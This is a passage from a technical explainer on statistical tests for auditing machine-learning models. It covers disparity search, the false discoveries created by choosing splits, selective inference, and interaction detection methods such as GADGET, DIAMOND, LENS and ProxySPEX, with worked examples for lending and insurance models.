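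Tramèr and colleagues also planted ten disparities in a synthetic population of about a million. FairTest made no false discoveries. It reliably found strong disparities in groups of a few hundred people, but often missed weak ones in groups of that size.

FairTest also searched data on 86,359 patients for uneven errors in a model that predicts hospital visits from insurance claims. Errors grew with age, most of all among patients with earlier urgent-care treatment, whose average error was 1.07 at ages 61 to 99 and 0.33 at younger ages. Among high-confidence predictions, however, error had almost no correlation with age, so Tramèr and colleagues suggested adjusting insurance premiums automatically only for patients with such predictions, about half the total.

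### Slice Finder's error budget

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which looks for groups, or slices, where a model predicts badly. It compares the average loss, a measure of prediction error, inside and outside each slice. The difference must be significant and exceed a minimum effect size. For a model that predicts income from census data, the largest slice it found was 14,065 married people, whose loss was 0.58 standard deviations higher than everyone else's.

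The number of tests is not known in advance because the user can keep asking Slice Finder for more slices. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each significant result. This keeps the expected number of false findings below a set fraction of the expected number of findings. Slice Finder uses the entire budget on every test, so one non-significant result leaves nothing for later slices. It tests large slices with few conditions first, since these are more likely to be real problems.

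Chung and colleagues do not describe setting aside half the data for testing, and they apply the minimum effect size before the significance test, on the same data. With a minimum of 0.4 standard deviations, a slice of 25 cases that passes has a test statistic of at least about 0.4 × √25 = 2, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 2% of harmless slices of this size would pass by chance, and the other 98% would not count as tests in alpha-investing. Large slices are much safer because the same minimum requires a higher statistic, about 8 for 400 cases.

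### Why the p-value of a chosen split is too small

Suppose a model approves half of 400 random queries, and 50 yes/no inputs have no effect on its decisions. If the auditor picks one of these inputs in advance, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tree tests all 50 and reports the input with the smallest p-value. The chance that 50 independent p-values all exceed p is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals one half at p = 0.014. In half of such audits, the reported input therefore has a p-value below 0.014 and appears to change the approval rate by more than 12 percentage points.

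| Irrelevant inputs searched | Median p-value of the best one | Median p-value of that input on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.5 |

The search inflates the estimated effect as well as its significance. On new queries, the chosen input's average effect is zero.

Numerical inputs make this worse, because the tree also chooses the cut-off. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) simulated trees on 200 cases with ten numerical inputs. For every split, they calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two branches, without correcting for the search that chose the split. These intervals contained the true difference 83% of the time at the top of the tree, 41% at the second level and 55% at the third.

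### The cost of a held-out half

Testing on data that the search has not used avoids this problem, but leaves fewer cases for both the search and the test. Suppose one of the 50 inputs is housing status and the other 49 are irrelevant. As in the first section's example, the approval rate is 60% for homeowners and 45% for tenants. The table gives the approximate chance that an audit identifies housing and finds it significant.

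| Method | 400 queries | 800 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and test on all queries, corrected for 50 inputs | 39% | 83% | over 99% |
| Search on one half, test the best input on the other | 21% | 58% | 98% |

With 400 total queries, housing has the smallest p-value in the search half only 37% of the time. The test half confirms it in 56% of those cases, which gives the 21% overall.

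The Bonferroni correction works better here than in a full tree because we know there are exactly 50 tests. The tests in a full tree are much harder to count, and CHAID's multiplier leaves out many of them. Testing on separate data doesn't require this count.

An analyst with only 400 survey responses has to accept the loss of power, but an auditor can avoid almost all of it by sending another 1,600 queries. The new queries can also be more informative than a random half of the old ones. If the tree suggests that housing and age interact, the auditor can take new cases, change only those two inputs and compute the four-output contrast from the first section. This estimates the interaction without random variation from the other inputs.

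An auditor who uses a test result to revise a hypothesis needs a new sample to test the revised version. FairTest therefore requires the user to specify how many rounds of investigation they plan, and it reserves a separate test set for each. For the Staples data, it reported 21 groups when the user planned one round, 15 with two rounds and 13 with three. The most affected group was the same each time. The number of real user profiles limits FairTest's sample size, because extra queries about the same people do not enlarge the sample.

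### Selective inference

Neufeld and colleagues use all the data for both the search and the test. Their method, selective inference, calculates the p-value only among data sets that would have produced the same split.

Suppose the tree is choosing between two balanced, unrelated yes/no inputs with ordinary p-values of 0.014 and 0.028. It chooses the first. It would have made that choice only if the first input's p-value was below 0.028. If that input has no effect, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.028, so the chance of 0.014 or less is one half. The selective p-value is therefore 0.014/0.028 = 0.5. If the first input's ordinary p-value were one in a million, its selective p-value would be 0.00004, which is still strong evidence of an effect.

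For a real tree, the method varies the difference between the two branches, keeps the rest of the variation in the data fixed, and finds every difference for which CART would still make the split. In one published example, the observed difference was −14.9, and CART would have made the same split for any difference between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. The p-value compares −14.9 only with other values in those two ranges.

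In the simulations, this method's 95% intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time at every level. The method also detected more of the true splits than holding out half the data did, because it grew the tree on all the data.

The method can still have little power when two splits are almost equally good. If the two inputs in the example had p-values of one in a million and two in a million, the selective p-value would again be 0.5, although both inputs clearly matter. Neufeld and colleagues found that the confidence intervals can become extremely wide when small changes in the data would alter the tree.

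They also reanalysed a study of how much people eat. CART and a conditional inference tree both split first at a hunger score of 1.8. The conditional inference tree gave a p-value below 0.001, and selective inference gave 0.44. The two tests have different null hypotheses. The first result is evidence of a linear relationship between hunger and calories, while the second gives little evidence that people above and below 1.8 differ in calories eaten. An auditor who reports a cut-off as a feature of a model needs evidence for the cut-off itself.

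*Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* (2024) adds random noise to the score of each candidate split before the tree chooses one. It aims to avoid the drawbacks of both holding out half the data and using the earlier selective method. The noise makes the choice depend less sharply on the data, which leaves more information for the test.

Exact selective p-values require normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, though Neufeld and colleagues found that the error rate stays approximately right without normality. Deterministic models are a further problem because their outputs have no random error. This is one reason Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, call the p-values from their own interaction tests heuristic. An auditor who can query the model can use a fresh sample instead, which is simpler and needs none of these assumptions.

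### GADGET: splitting on changes in an effect

Even a valid p-value for a split in an ordinary tree is evidence only of an association. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, whose tree instead splits the data to find regions in which each input has the same effect on every case.

GADGET starts by measuring how an input affects the model's output in individual cases. For each case, it changes the input across a grid of values while keeping the other inputs fixed, and records the outputs as a curve. In one example, a model of bike rentals, the curves for the hour of the day have a different shape on working days than on other days. The average of all the curves, known as a partial dependence curve, hides this difference.

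The program subtracts from each curve its own mean, so that only the effect of the chosen input remains. For input j and a region A of the data, it then calculates

R_j(A) = Σ Σ (h_ij(x) − h̄_j(x))²,

where h_ij(x) is the centred curve of case i at grid value x, and h̄_j(x) is the average of these curves in the region. The sums run over the grid values and the cases in A. GADGET tries every cut on every candidate input and adds up R_j in the two resulting regions for all the inputs of interest. It chooses the cut with the smallest total.

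Main effects cancel out of this measure. In the additive example at the start of the previous section, turning x₂ on raises the rate of yes answers by 20 points whatever the value of x₁. If the model reports these rates as scores, all the centred curves for x₂ run from −10 to 10, so R is zero and no split can reduce it, whereas CHAID splits on both inputs. Under exclusive-or, turning x₂ on raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half, so R is large, and a split on x₁ reduces it to zero. A GADGET split that brings the curves for x₂ closer together is therefore evidence that x₂ interacts with the splitting input.

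GADGET can find an exclusive-or among three inputs, provided all three are inputs of interest. A split on x₂ makes x₂ constant within each region, so its own curves no longer vary and the total falls by a third, even though the curves for x₁ and x₃ still differ. A split on an irrelevant input would leave the total unchanged. If x₁ were the only input of interest, no first split would help.

Computing the curves for 500 cases, 50 inputs and 20 grid values takes 500,000 model queries, though the program can reuse the outputs at every node.

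### How well GADGET finds known interactions

Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases from a function in which the slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was nearly flat, as if x₁ had no effect. GADGET's single split, at x₃ = −0.003, removed 99% of the variation between curves.

Correlated inputs are harder because the curves include unrealistic cases that were absent from the model's training data. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₃. With partial dependence curves, GADGET chose the wrong input for its first split in 30% of the runs. It never did so with accumulated local effects (ALE), which measure how the prediction responds to small changes in an input, using only cases that already have a nearby value. At correlations up to 0.7, every version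 chose correctly.

Another experiment used a function in which the slope of x₁ takes five values, depending on nested conditions on four other inputs. The model was a set of boosted trees restricted to the correct interactions. GADGET always found the first split, but its success with later splits depended on how it measured the effects. Besides the two types of curve, Herbinger and colleagues tried Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs.

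| Measure of effect | Runs with the correct second-level splits | Median number of regions (correct answer: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 90% | 5 |
| ALE | 93% | 7 |
| Shapley values, recalculated after each split | 87% | 5 |
| Shapley values, calculated once | 10% | 2 |

Shapley values divide an interaction equally among its inputs, so a three-way interaction adds only a third of its size to each. Recalculating the values inside a region where one input is fixed turns it into a two-way interaction, which is easier to detect. With accumulated local effects (ALE), GADGET found the right inputs but tended to keep splitting afterwards.

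### PINT: which inputs to include

GADGET has nothing to split on when a model is exactly additive, but trained models rarely are, and GADGET does not test its splits for significance. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or when another split would achieve too little compared with the previous one.

Herbinger and colleagues showed the consequences with a function in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. A third input was a noisy copy of x₂, and a fourth was irrelevant. They trained a support vector machine on 300 or 500 cases. GADGET split on the noisy copy in every setting and sometimes on the irrelevant input.

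Their remedy is a permutation procedure called PINT, which selects the inputs before GADGET starts:

1. Shuffle the outcomes in the training data, which breaks their relationship with all the inputs but keeps the correlations between inputs.
2. Train the model again on the shuffled data and calculate R for every input.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
4. Keep an input only if its R in the original model is larger than the 95th percentile of its values in the retrained models. With 100 repetitions, at most four of them may have a larger R.

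In the same experiment, PINT always excluded the noisy copy and the irrelevant input. It kept both x₁ and x₂, with a few exceptions when ALE was used. GADGET then split only on inputs that really interact, and its trees tended to be smaller.

Shuffling the outcomes removes the main effects along with the interactions, as in the faulty shuffle test for intersectional bias. The problem is less severe here because main effects do not contribute directly to R. But a model can create small false interactions while approximating a strong main effect, and the models retrained on shuffled data have no main effect to approximate. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. They prove that its false-positive rate for an input is at most 5% plus a term that is zero if the model is no more likely to learn a false interaction from the real data than from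 shuffled data. They expect this condition to hold usually, but give a counterexample with strongly dependent inputs.

The 5% also applies to each input separately. With 50 inputs that do not interact, PINT could let through two or three on average.

PINT has a more basic limitation for an outside auditor, because it requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model. It also tests whether an interaction exists in the training data. If a lender's model has learned a false interaction between age and housing, that interaction still affects applicants, and an auditor should report it if it is large enough to matter. GADGET needs only query access, so the auditor can use it to propose feature pairs and then measure each pair's four-output contrast on new cases.

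## Fitted models tested for false interactions: knockoffs, replication and a strength floor

As the first section showed, a large enough sample makes even a one-percentage-point difference in approval rates significant. The number of queries needed follows from the formula for chi-square with two yes/no variables, nφ², where n is the number of queries and φ (phi) is the correlation between the variables. If a model approves about half of all applicants and the two groups are equal in size, a one-point difference gives a φ of 0.01, which becomes significant at the 5% level at about 38,000 queries.

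The same calculation works for interactions. The auditor could code two inputs as 1 for on and −1 for off, send the same number of queries for each of the four combinations, and test whether the product of the inputs is associated with approval. A φ of 0.01 would then mean that switching one input on changes the effect of the other by two percentage points. The table shows how many queries this test needs, with and without a Bonferroni correction for all pairs of 50 inputs or all triples of 1,000.

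| φ | One test | Corrected for 1,225 pairs | Corrected for 166 million triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384 | 1,680 | 3,970 |
| 0.01 | 38,400 | 168,000 | 397,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 16.8 million | 39.7 million |

Correcting for 1,225 pairs multiplies the number of queries needed by 4.4, and correcting for 166 million triples by about 10, so correction only delays the finding. Gao and Sun obtained about seven million predictions a second from one graphics card. Four minutes at that speed gives 1.7 billion predictions, enough for a φ of 0.0001 to pass the correction for 1,225 pairs. In the comparison of two groups, a φ of that size is a difference of one approval in 10,000.

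Ecologists have the same problem with computer simulations, which they can run as often as they like. *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, by White, Rassweiler and colleagues, describes a study of a simulated reef that compared three formulas for how fast lobsters eat their prey. With a sample size of 24,000, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. But the published test statistic implies that the choice of formula accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation, and the researchers who ran the simulation concluded from plots that it made little difference.

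White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis is false from the start, because the programmer has put different formulas into the simulation. An auditor has no such knowledge of a lender's model, and if the model is a short list of written rules, many pairs of inputs may not interact at all. But trained models, as Gao and Sun observe, have some interaction in nearly every pair of inputs, because they also fit noise. If all 1,225 pairs interact slightly, a test that flags all of them has a family-wise error rate of zero because every flag is correct, but the resulting list is useless.

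*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for simulations. After at least 30 runs, the researcher divides the variance of the results by their mean, then adds one run at a time and stops when this ratio has barely changed for a set number of runs. The rule keeps researchers from adding runs just to make a difference significant. But it only shows that the variance estimate has settled, and researchers must still decide how large a difference matters. It also works poorly for interactions, because when two inputs do not interact, the four-output contrast averages close to zero, and dividing by that average makes the ratio unstable.

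### P-values for outputs without noise

Heiß and colleagues' method, SAILS, searches for the inputs that interact with one chosen input. In one example, the chosen input is solar radiation in a boosted-tree model of electricity demand in Tetouan, Morocco. Heiß and colleagues call their p-values heuristic, partly because a deterministic model's outputs have no random error.

SAILS divides the range of radiation into intervals. For each case, it moves radiation from one end of its interval to the other and records the change in predicted demand. If radiation interacts with nothing, this change is the same for every case in the interval. SAILS then fits a surrogate to the changes, with a smooth curve for each of the other inputs, and uses an F-test to check whether each curve is flat. It combines the p-values from the intervals and corrects for the number of inputs.

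The F-test compares each curve with the variation the surrogate leaves unexplained. In an ordinary regression this variation is mostly random noise, but here it consists of the surrogate's fitting errors and higher-order interactions. The p-value therefore depends on both the size of the interaction and how well the surrogate fits.

In simulations where some inputs did not interact at all with the chosen one, the heuristic made few errors. In the electricity model, it flagged all six other inputs, with values between 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The surrogates explained 96% of the variation on average, so little variation remained to compare the curves with. The values don't directly measure how much any of the six interactions changes the predicted demand.

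### A minimum size in the null hypothesis

White and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter. An auditor can build this minimum, or strength floor, into the test by changing the null hypothesis from "no interaction" to "an interaction no larger than the floor".

Suppose an auditor decides that an interaction in a lending model matters if switching one input on changes the effect of another by more than five percentage points. The table gives the test statistics for interactions of two and eight points when the estimates equal the true values and approval rates are near 50%. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic is above 1.64.

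| Queries per combination | Two points, tested against zero | Two points, tested against the floor | Eight points, tested against the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 40,000 | 4 | −6 | 6 |

Extra queries eventually make the two-point interaction significant when the auditor tests against zero. In a test against the floor, more queries make that interaction less likely to pass and the eight-point interaction more likely to pass. Interactions just above the floor still take many queries to confirm. The auditor needs about 108,000 per combination for an even chance of confirming one of 5.5 points.

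If the lender discloses the model's numerical scores and the model is deterministic, the auditor can calculate the contrast for any applicant exactly and compare it with the floor. The only uncertainty left is whether the chosen applicants represent the rest.

### DIAMOND: dummy inputs as a control

Querying a model, however many times, cannot reveal whether it learned an interaction from a real pattern or from noise in its training data. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DIAMOND that aims to report only real patterns.

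DIAMOND creates a dummy copy of each input, called a knockoff, without using the outcomes. Swapping any input with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged, so a knockoff has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original does. Knockoffs must also contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs provide. DIAMOND then trains a model on the real inputs and the knockoffs and ranks every pair by interaction score. Any pair that includes a knockoff is false, so DIAMOND uses the number of these pairs near the top of the ranking to estimate how many of the top pairs of real inputs are false.

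Suppose 20 pairs of real inputs score above some cut-off, along with six pairs that include a knockoff. One of the six consists of two knockoffs. The estimate of false pairs has two parts:

- Some false pairs contain no relevant input. Each member of such a pair is equally likely to be a real input or a knockoff, so for every pair of two knockoffs there should be two mixed pairs and one false pair of real inputs. This accounts for three of the six knockoff pairs and predicts one false pair of real inputs.
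- The other three knockoff pairs combine a knockoff with a relevant input. An irrelevant real input is as likely to appear in such a pair as a knockoff, so this predicts three more false pairs.

The estimate is four false pairs out of 20, or 20%. In general, the estimated number of false pairs is the number of pairs with at least one knockoff minus twice the number with two. DIAMOND uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false pairs within the user's target.

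Ordinary interaction scores would bias this comparison because they tend to be high when both inputs have strong main effects, even if the two do not interact. Knockoffs have no main effects, so their pairs score lower than false pairs of real inputs, and the estimate comes out too low. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) describes an earlier method that divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two inputs' individual scores. DIAMOND instead predicts the pair's score from the individual scores and keeps only the residual. Without this step, the false discovery rate exceeded the target.

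Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested DIAMOND on ten functions from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. Each data set had 20,000 rows and 30 inputs, ten of which affected the outcome. DIAMOND kept the false discovery rate within its target of 0.2 with neural networks, boosted trees and several other types of model.

They also tried permutation p-values, using the procedure from *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, which keeps the additive effects and shuffles the residuals. Neither the Benjamini–Hochberg correction nor its stricter variant for dependent tests controlled the false discovery rate. The stricter variant works under any dependence if the p-values are valid, so the p-values must have been too small. An audit of interactions needs a null hypothesis of additivity, but using one does not guarantee valid p-values for a trained network.

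Chen, Jiang and colleagues report that DIAMOND is robust to bad knockoffs. When they made knockoffs by shuffling each input separately, the false discovery rate stayed under control, although the method found fewer interactions. But the simulated inputs appear to be independent, and for independent inputs a shuffled copy meets both conditions for a knockoff. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that DIAMOND is robust to bad knockoffs when inputs are correlated, which is the difficult case.

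The results on real data also depend on the type of model. In records of 442 diabetes patients, DIAMOND found an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides with three types of model. With a transformer, it found two others, between blood pressure and high-density lipoproteins and between age and sex. Some of the pairs it found in fruit-fly data had no direct support in earlier research, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues justified these through chains of known interactions with other proteins. This is weak evidence, because many unrelated pairs probably have such a chain between them.

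### LENS: two models trained on separate data

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, replaces the dummy inputs with a second model. If an interaction comes from noise in one training set, a model trained on other data should not reproduce it. The method works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts. Train a model on the first part and another on the second, using the same algorithm.
2. For each pair of inputs and each model, set the two inputs to every combination of up to 12 values each, take the other inputs from real cases, and average the predictions. Removing the main effects, as in the first section's example, leaves a residual table that contains only the interaction.
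3. Measure how much of the first model's residual table the second model reproduces.
4. Use the third part of the data to test whether the reproduced interaction is larger than a floor.
5. Apply one correction to the p-values of all the pairs, using the stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The strength of an interaction, a, is the root mean square of the cells in the first model's residual table. If r₁ and r₂ are the two models' tables, the share that the second model reproduces is

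θ = (average of r₁ × r₂) / (average of r₁ × r₁),

where the averages run over the cells. If every cell in the second table is half as large as in the first, θ is 0.5.

A second table of the same strength does not count if its pattern is different. In the first section's example, the residuals were 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and 13.3 in the third. If the second model had the same residuals with the first and third rows swapped, θ would be −0.5. The two models' interactions would be equally strong but would affect different cases.

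The reproduced strength is θ × a. To pass, it has to be significantly larger than each of these amounts:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model;
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

Gao and Sun illustrate the test with 678,013 French motor insurance policies, measuring effects on the logarithm of the claim rate. In one split of the data, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand. Its strength was 0.151, and the second model reproduced 78% of it, or 0.118. The threshold was 0.038. The fifth strongest interaction, between a car's age and the region, had a strength of 0.060, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

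With 179,000 cases in the third part of the data, the test statistics for these two pairs were about 370 and −270. The significance level hardly matters at such values. Raising it from 1% to 20% did not change the results for any simulated data set. The thresholds determine which pairs pass, so choosing them is the most important decision in the test.

Training two models also takes much less compute than a permutation test that retrains the model for every shuffle. With 100 retrained models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/101, far too large to pass a correction for 1,225 pairs. Gao and Sun calculate that confirming three interactions would take about 63,000 retrained models, or five days on the graphics card that completes LENS in four minutes. They also tried using a normal curve to estimate smaller p-values from 100 retrained models, but this listed 74 pairs for a function with three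 interactions.

### LENS against DIAMOND

On the same function, which had 50 inputs, LENS with boosted trees reported exactly the three real interactions in 19 of 20 runs. Gao and Sun then compared it with DIAMOND on the ten functions that Chen, Jiang and colleagues had used. Those functions contain 104 interacting pairs, but 40 have a strength below 2% of the spread of the outputs. Gao and Sun call the other 64 material. With boosted trees, LENS found 91% of these and DIAMOND found 45%. LENS reported no false pairs, while about 7% of the pairs DIAMOND reported were false, well within its target.

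The definition of material pairs favours LENS because it uses the same 2% threshold as LENS's floor. But LENS also found 62% of all the interacting pairs, compared with 31%, so its advantage does not come from this definition alone.

The difference was larger when the function had no interactions. Gao and Sun tried both methods on an additive function of 50 inputs, two of which had curved effects. DIAMOND reported at least one interaction in 90% of the runs and LENS in 10%. Every such report is false, so DIAMOND far exceeded its target of 0.2. Chen, Jiang and colleagues could not have discovered this on their ten functions, which all contain interactions.

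In 96% of DIAMOND's false pairs, both inputs had main effects. *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures* found a related weakness in two regression methods that select interacting pairs. On data without interactions, the two methods averaged 3.6 and 4.7 false pairs per run when the main effects were linear, and 6.6 and 6.7 when they were curved. The 
curved effects led to more false pairs because an interaction term can make up for a badly fitted curve.

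Each paper compares its own method with competing methods that its authors ran themselves. Gao and Sun also chose the 2% floor after pilot runs, though they left those runs out of the results. Their finding about additive functions is still a serious problem for DIAMOND, because they used its published code and the same target rate as its developers.

### What happens without the floor

Replication removes interactions that only one model has learned, but two models trained by the same algorithm can contain the same false interaction. Suppose the true function is ax₁ + bx₂, with inputs coded as 1 and −1, and the algorithm grows a tree that splits on x₁ and then splits on x₂ only where x₁ is 1. The tree's output includes the term (b/2)x₁x₂, although the true function has no interaction. If the algorithm grows the same tree on new data, the second model will include the same term.

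Such shared mistakes may be tiny, but θ measures only the proportion that the second model reproduces, so it can be close to 1 however weak the interaction is. Comparing each pair with the typical strength of all pairs does not help when every interaction in the model is an artefact. When Gao and Sun removed the 2% floor but kept the two relative thresholds, LENS with a neural network reported on average 403 of the 1,225 pairs for the additive function of 50 inputs. The typical false pair reproduced 0.16% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for the real interactions in the three-interaction function.

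The table shows how the choice of floor affects the results. The false findings come from additive functions with 10, 30 and 50 inputs, some of them correlated.

| Floor, as a share of the spread | Material pairs found, boosted trees | Material pairs found, neural network | Additive runs with a false pair, boosted trees | Additive runs with a false pair, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
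| 1% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 45% |
| 2% | 91% | 100% | 6% | 7% |
| 3% | 82% | 88% | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

A floor needs to apply to the size of an interaction, not its share of the pair's total effect, which is what Friedman and Popescu's H² statistic measures. In the function 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.01x₃x₄, with independent, balanced inputs coded as 1 and −1, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 100 times as strong as the one between x₃ and x₄. But H² is only 1/101 for the first pair, because x₁ also has a large main effect, and 1 for the second pair, which has no main effects. On twelve test functions with boosted trees, ranking pairs by strength put 88% of the interacting pairs in the top 15, while ranking them by H² put 48% there.

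The 2% floor can miss interactions that affect small groups, because strength is an average over everyone. Suppose two characteristics each apply to 5% of applicants, and a model changes scores only for people who have both. The interaction's strength is the change in score multiplied by √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 0.0475. To reach the floor, the model must change their scores by at least 0.42 standard deviations. A smaller change could still decide who gets a loan. An auditor concerned about such groups should set the floor on the four-output contrast, which measures the effect on the people concerned.

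Gao and Sun suggest that analysts replace the 2% with a tolerance that suits the application. For motor insurance, a floor of 0.01 on the log claim rate requires an interaction to change expected claims by at least about 1%. A lending auditor could set the floor in percentage points of approval before seeing any results.

### Correlated inputs

Neither replication nor a floor solves the problem of correlated inputs. Gao and Sun tested a function in which x₀ and x₁ interact and two other inputs are noisy copies of them, with a correlation of 0.9. LENS with boosted trees reported the real pair in every run, but in 19 of 20 runs it also reported two pairs that included a copy. DIAMOND instead missed the real pair in 45% to 80% of runs, depending on the model and the number of inputs.

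On both sets of training data, the boosted trees had used the copies as partial substitutes for the originals. The resulting interactions were about a seventh as strong as the real one. Raising the floor to 10% of the spread removed most of them but would also have removed 84% of the material pairs in the ten test functions. With a neural network, which hardly used the copies, LENS reported only the real pair in 56 of 60 runs.

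Gao and Sun count the pairs with copies as errors in their tables, because the function that generated the data does not contain these pairs. They also say that a test of the model's interactions is correct to report them. If one of the copies were a proxy for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, an auditor would want to know that the model had used it.

### Interactions in the model and in the world

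Whether an interaction is false therefore depends on the purpose of the analysis. An interaction learned from noise is false for a scientist who uses a model to study disease or car accidents, but real for an auditor of one deployed model, because it affects that model's predictions. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a long-running debate about whether explanations should cover only the black box or also the process that generated the data. It recommends understanding that process first and the model second, but an auditor has to start with the model.

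The interaction between a car's age and the region shows how the two aims conflict. Gao and Sun found that the first model had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, using a few hundred to a few thousand cars for each. The second model's corrections were similar in size but mostly did not match the first's. LENS rejected the interaction in all five splits of the data, which is the right decision for a scientist. But if an insurer used the first model to set prices, owners of new cars would pay more or less depending on where they live, for no good reason. An auditor who relied on LENS would not report this.

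Many interactions disappear this way. Gao and Sun also counted all the pairs that exceeded the floor in the first model, whether or not the second model reproduced them. The table gives averages over five splits for the insurance data and two credit data sets.

| Data | Candidate pairs | Above the floor in the first model | Kept by LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| French motor insurance | 36 | 23.4 | 12.0 |
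| HELOC credit applications | 253 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| UCI credit card holders | 253 | 41.0 | 5.2 |

For the credit applications, LENS discards 28 of the 30 interactions that exceed the floor in the first model. The flexible model also predicted repayment less accurately than an additive one, so its interactions as a whole did not improve its predictions. This gives a scientist a reason to ignore the interactions, but an auditor has more reason to report them because they still change applicants' scores.

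The methods answer different questions because they examine different models.

| Method | Model it examines | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | A new model trained on the inputs and their knockoffs | Which inputs interact in the data? |
| LENS | Two new models trained by the same algorithm | Which interactions does the algorithm learn repeatedly? |
| SAILS, GADGET, residual tables, four-output contrasts | The deployed model | Which interactions does this model contain? |

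DIAMOND cannot audit a model that is already in use, because it has to train a new one with twice as many inputs. LENS needs training data and two new models, but its residual table and floor require only predictions, so an outside auditor can apply them to the deployed model. Because the table contains averages, it can miss effects that cancel and can include unrealistic cases. The auditor should therefore use four-output contrasts on new, realistic cases to check the pairs the table identifies.

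Replication is useful to an auditor when a lender retrains its model regularly, because an interaction that appears after every training is likely to persist, while one caused by noise may be replaced by another in the next version. Replication can also help show whether the data support an interaction. If the lender provides its data and training code, the auditor can retrain the model on fresh data and compare the residual tables. An interaction that fails to replicate should stay in the report, with the evidence that the data do not support it.

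## Boosted trees fitted to masked language-model inputs: ProxySPEX

A text of 300 words contains about 4.5 million triples of words, far too many for an auditor to test one by one on a language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search that uses only a few thousand queries. Of the methods that work on large networks, it is the most similar to CHAID. It masks random words, records the model's output and fits decision trees that predict the output from the remaining words. It then uses these trees as a surrogate for the model and extracts the interactions from them.

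### Fourier coefficients

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of ProxySPEX, uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" is only positive after "never". Suppose a sentiment model gives the following scores, and the other four words don't affect them.

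| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 2 |
| "never" only | 2 |
| "fails" only | −3 |
| both | 3 |

Every set of words has a Fourier coefficient. To calculate it, add the scores of all masks that keep an even number of words from the set, subtract the scores of those that keep an odd number, and divide by the number of masks. In symbols, for a text of n words,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

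where T is the set, S is the set of words a mask keeps, and f(S) is the model's score. The example has four coefficients:

- no words: (2 + 2 − 3 + 3)/4 = 1, the average score;
- "never": (2 − 2 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1.5;
- "fails": (2 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 1;
- "never" and "fails": (2 − 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

A negative coefficient for a single word means the word raises the score. On average, keeping "never" raises the score by 3 and keeping "fails" lowers it by 2. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the four-output contrast from earlier sections, which is 3 − 2 + 3 + 2 = 6. In a longer text, it is a quarter of the average contrast over all ways of masking the other words.

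The squared coefficients, excluding the average, add up to the variance of the scores. Here they are 2.25, 1 and 2.25, so the interaction accounts for 41% of the variance.

### The search, step by step

ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Draw random masks, keeping each word with probability ½. The example sentence has only 64 possible masks, so an auditor could try them all. For a text of 256 words, Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384.
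2. Run the model on each masked text and record a number. For a classifier, this is the score of a class. For a model that writes answers, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked text.
3. Fit gradient boosted trees, a sequence of trees in which each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. The surrogate's prediction is the sum of all the trees.
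4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of each tree and add them up.
5. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to predict the outputs almost as well as the full set. The program can also re-estimate these coefficients by regression if that improves prediction.

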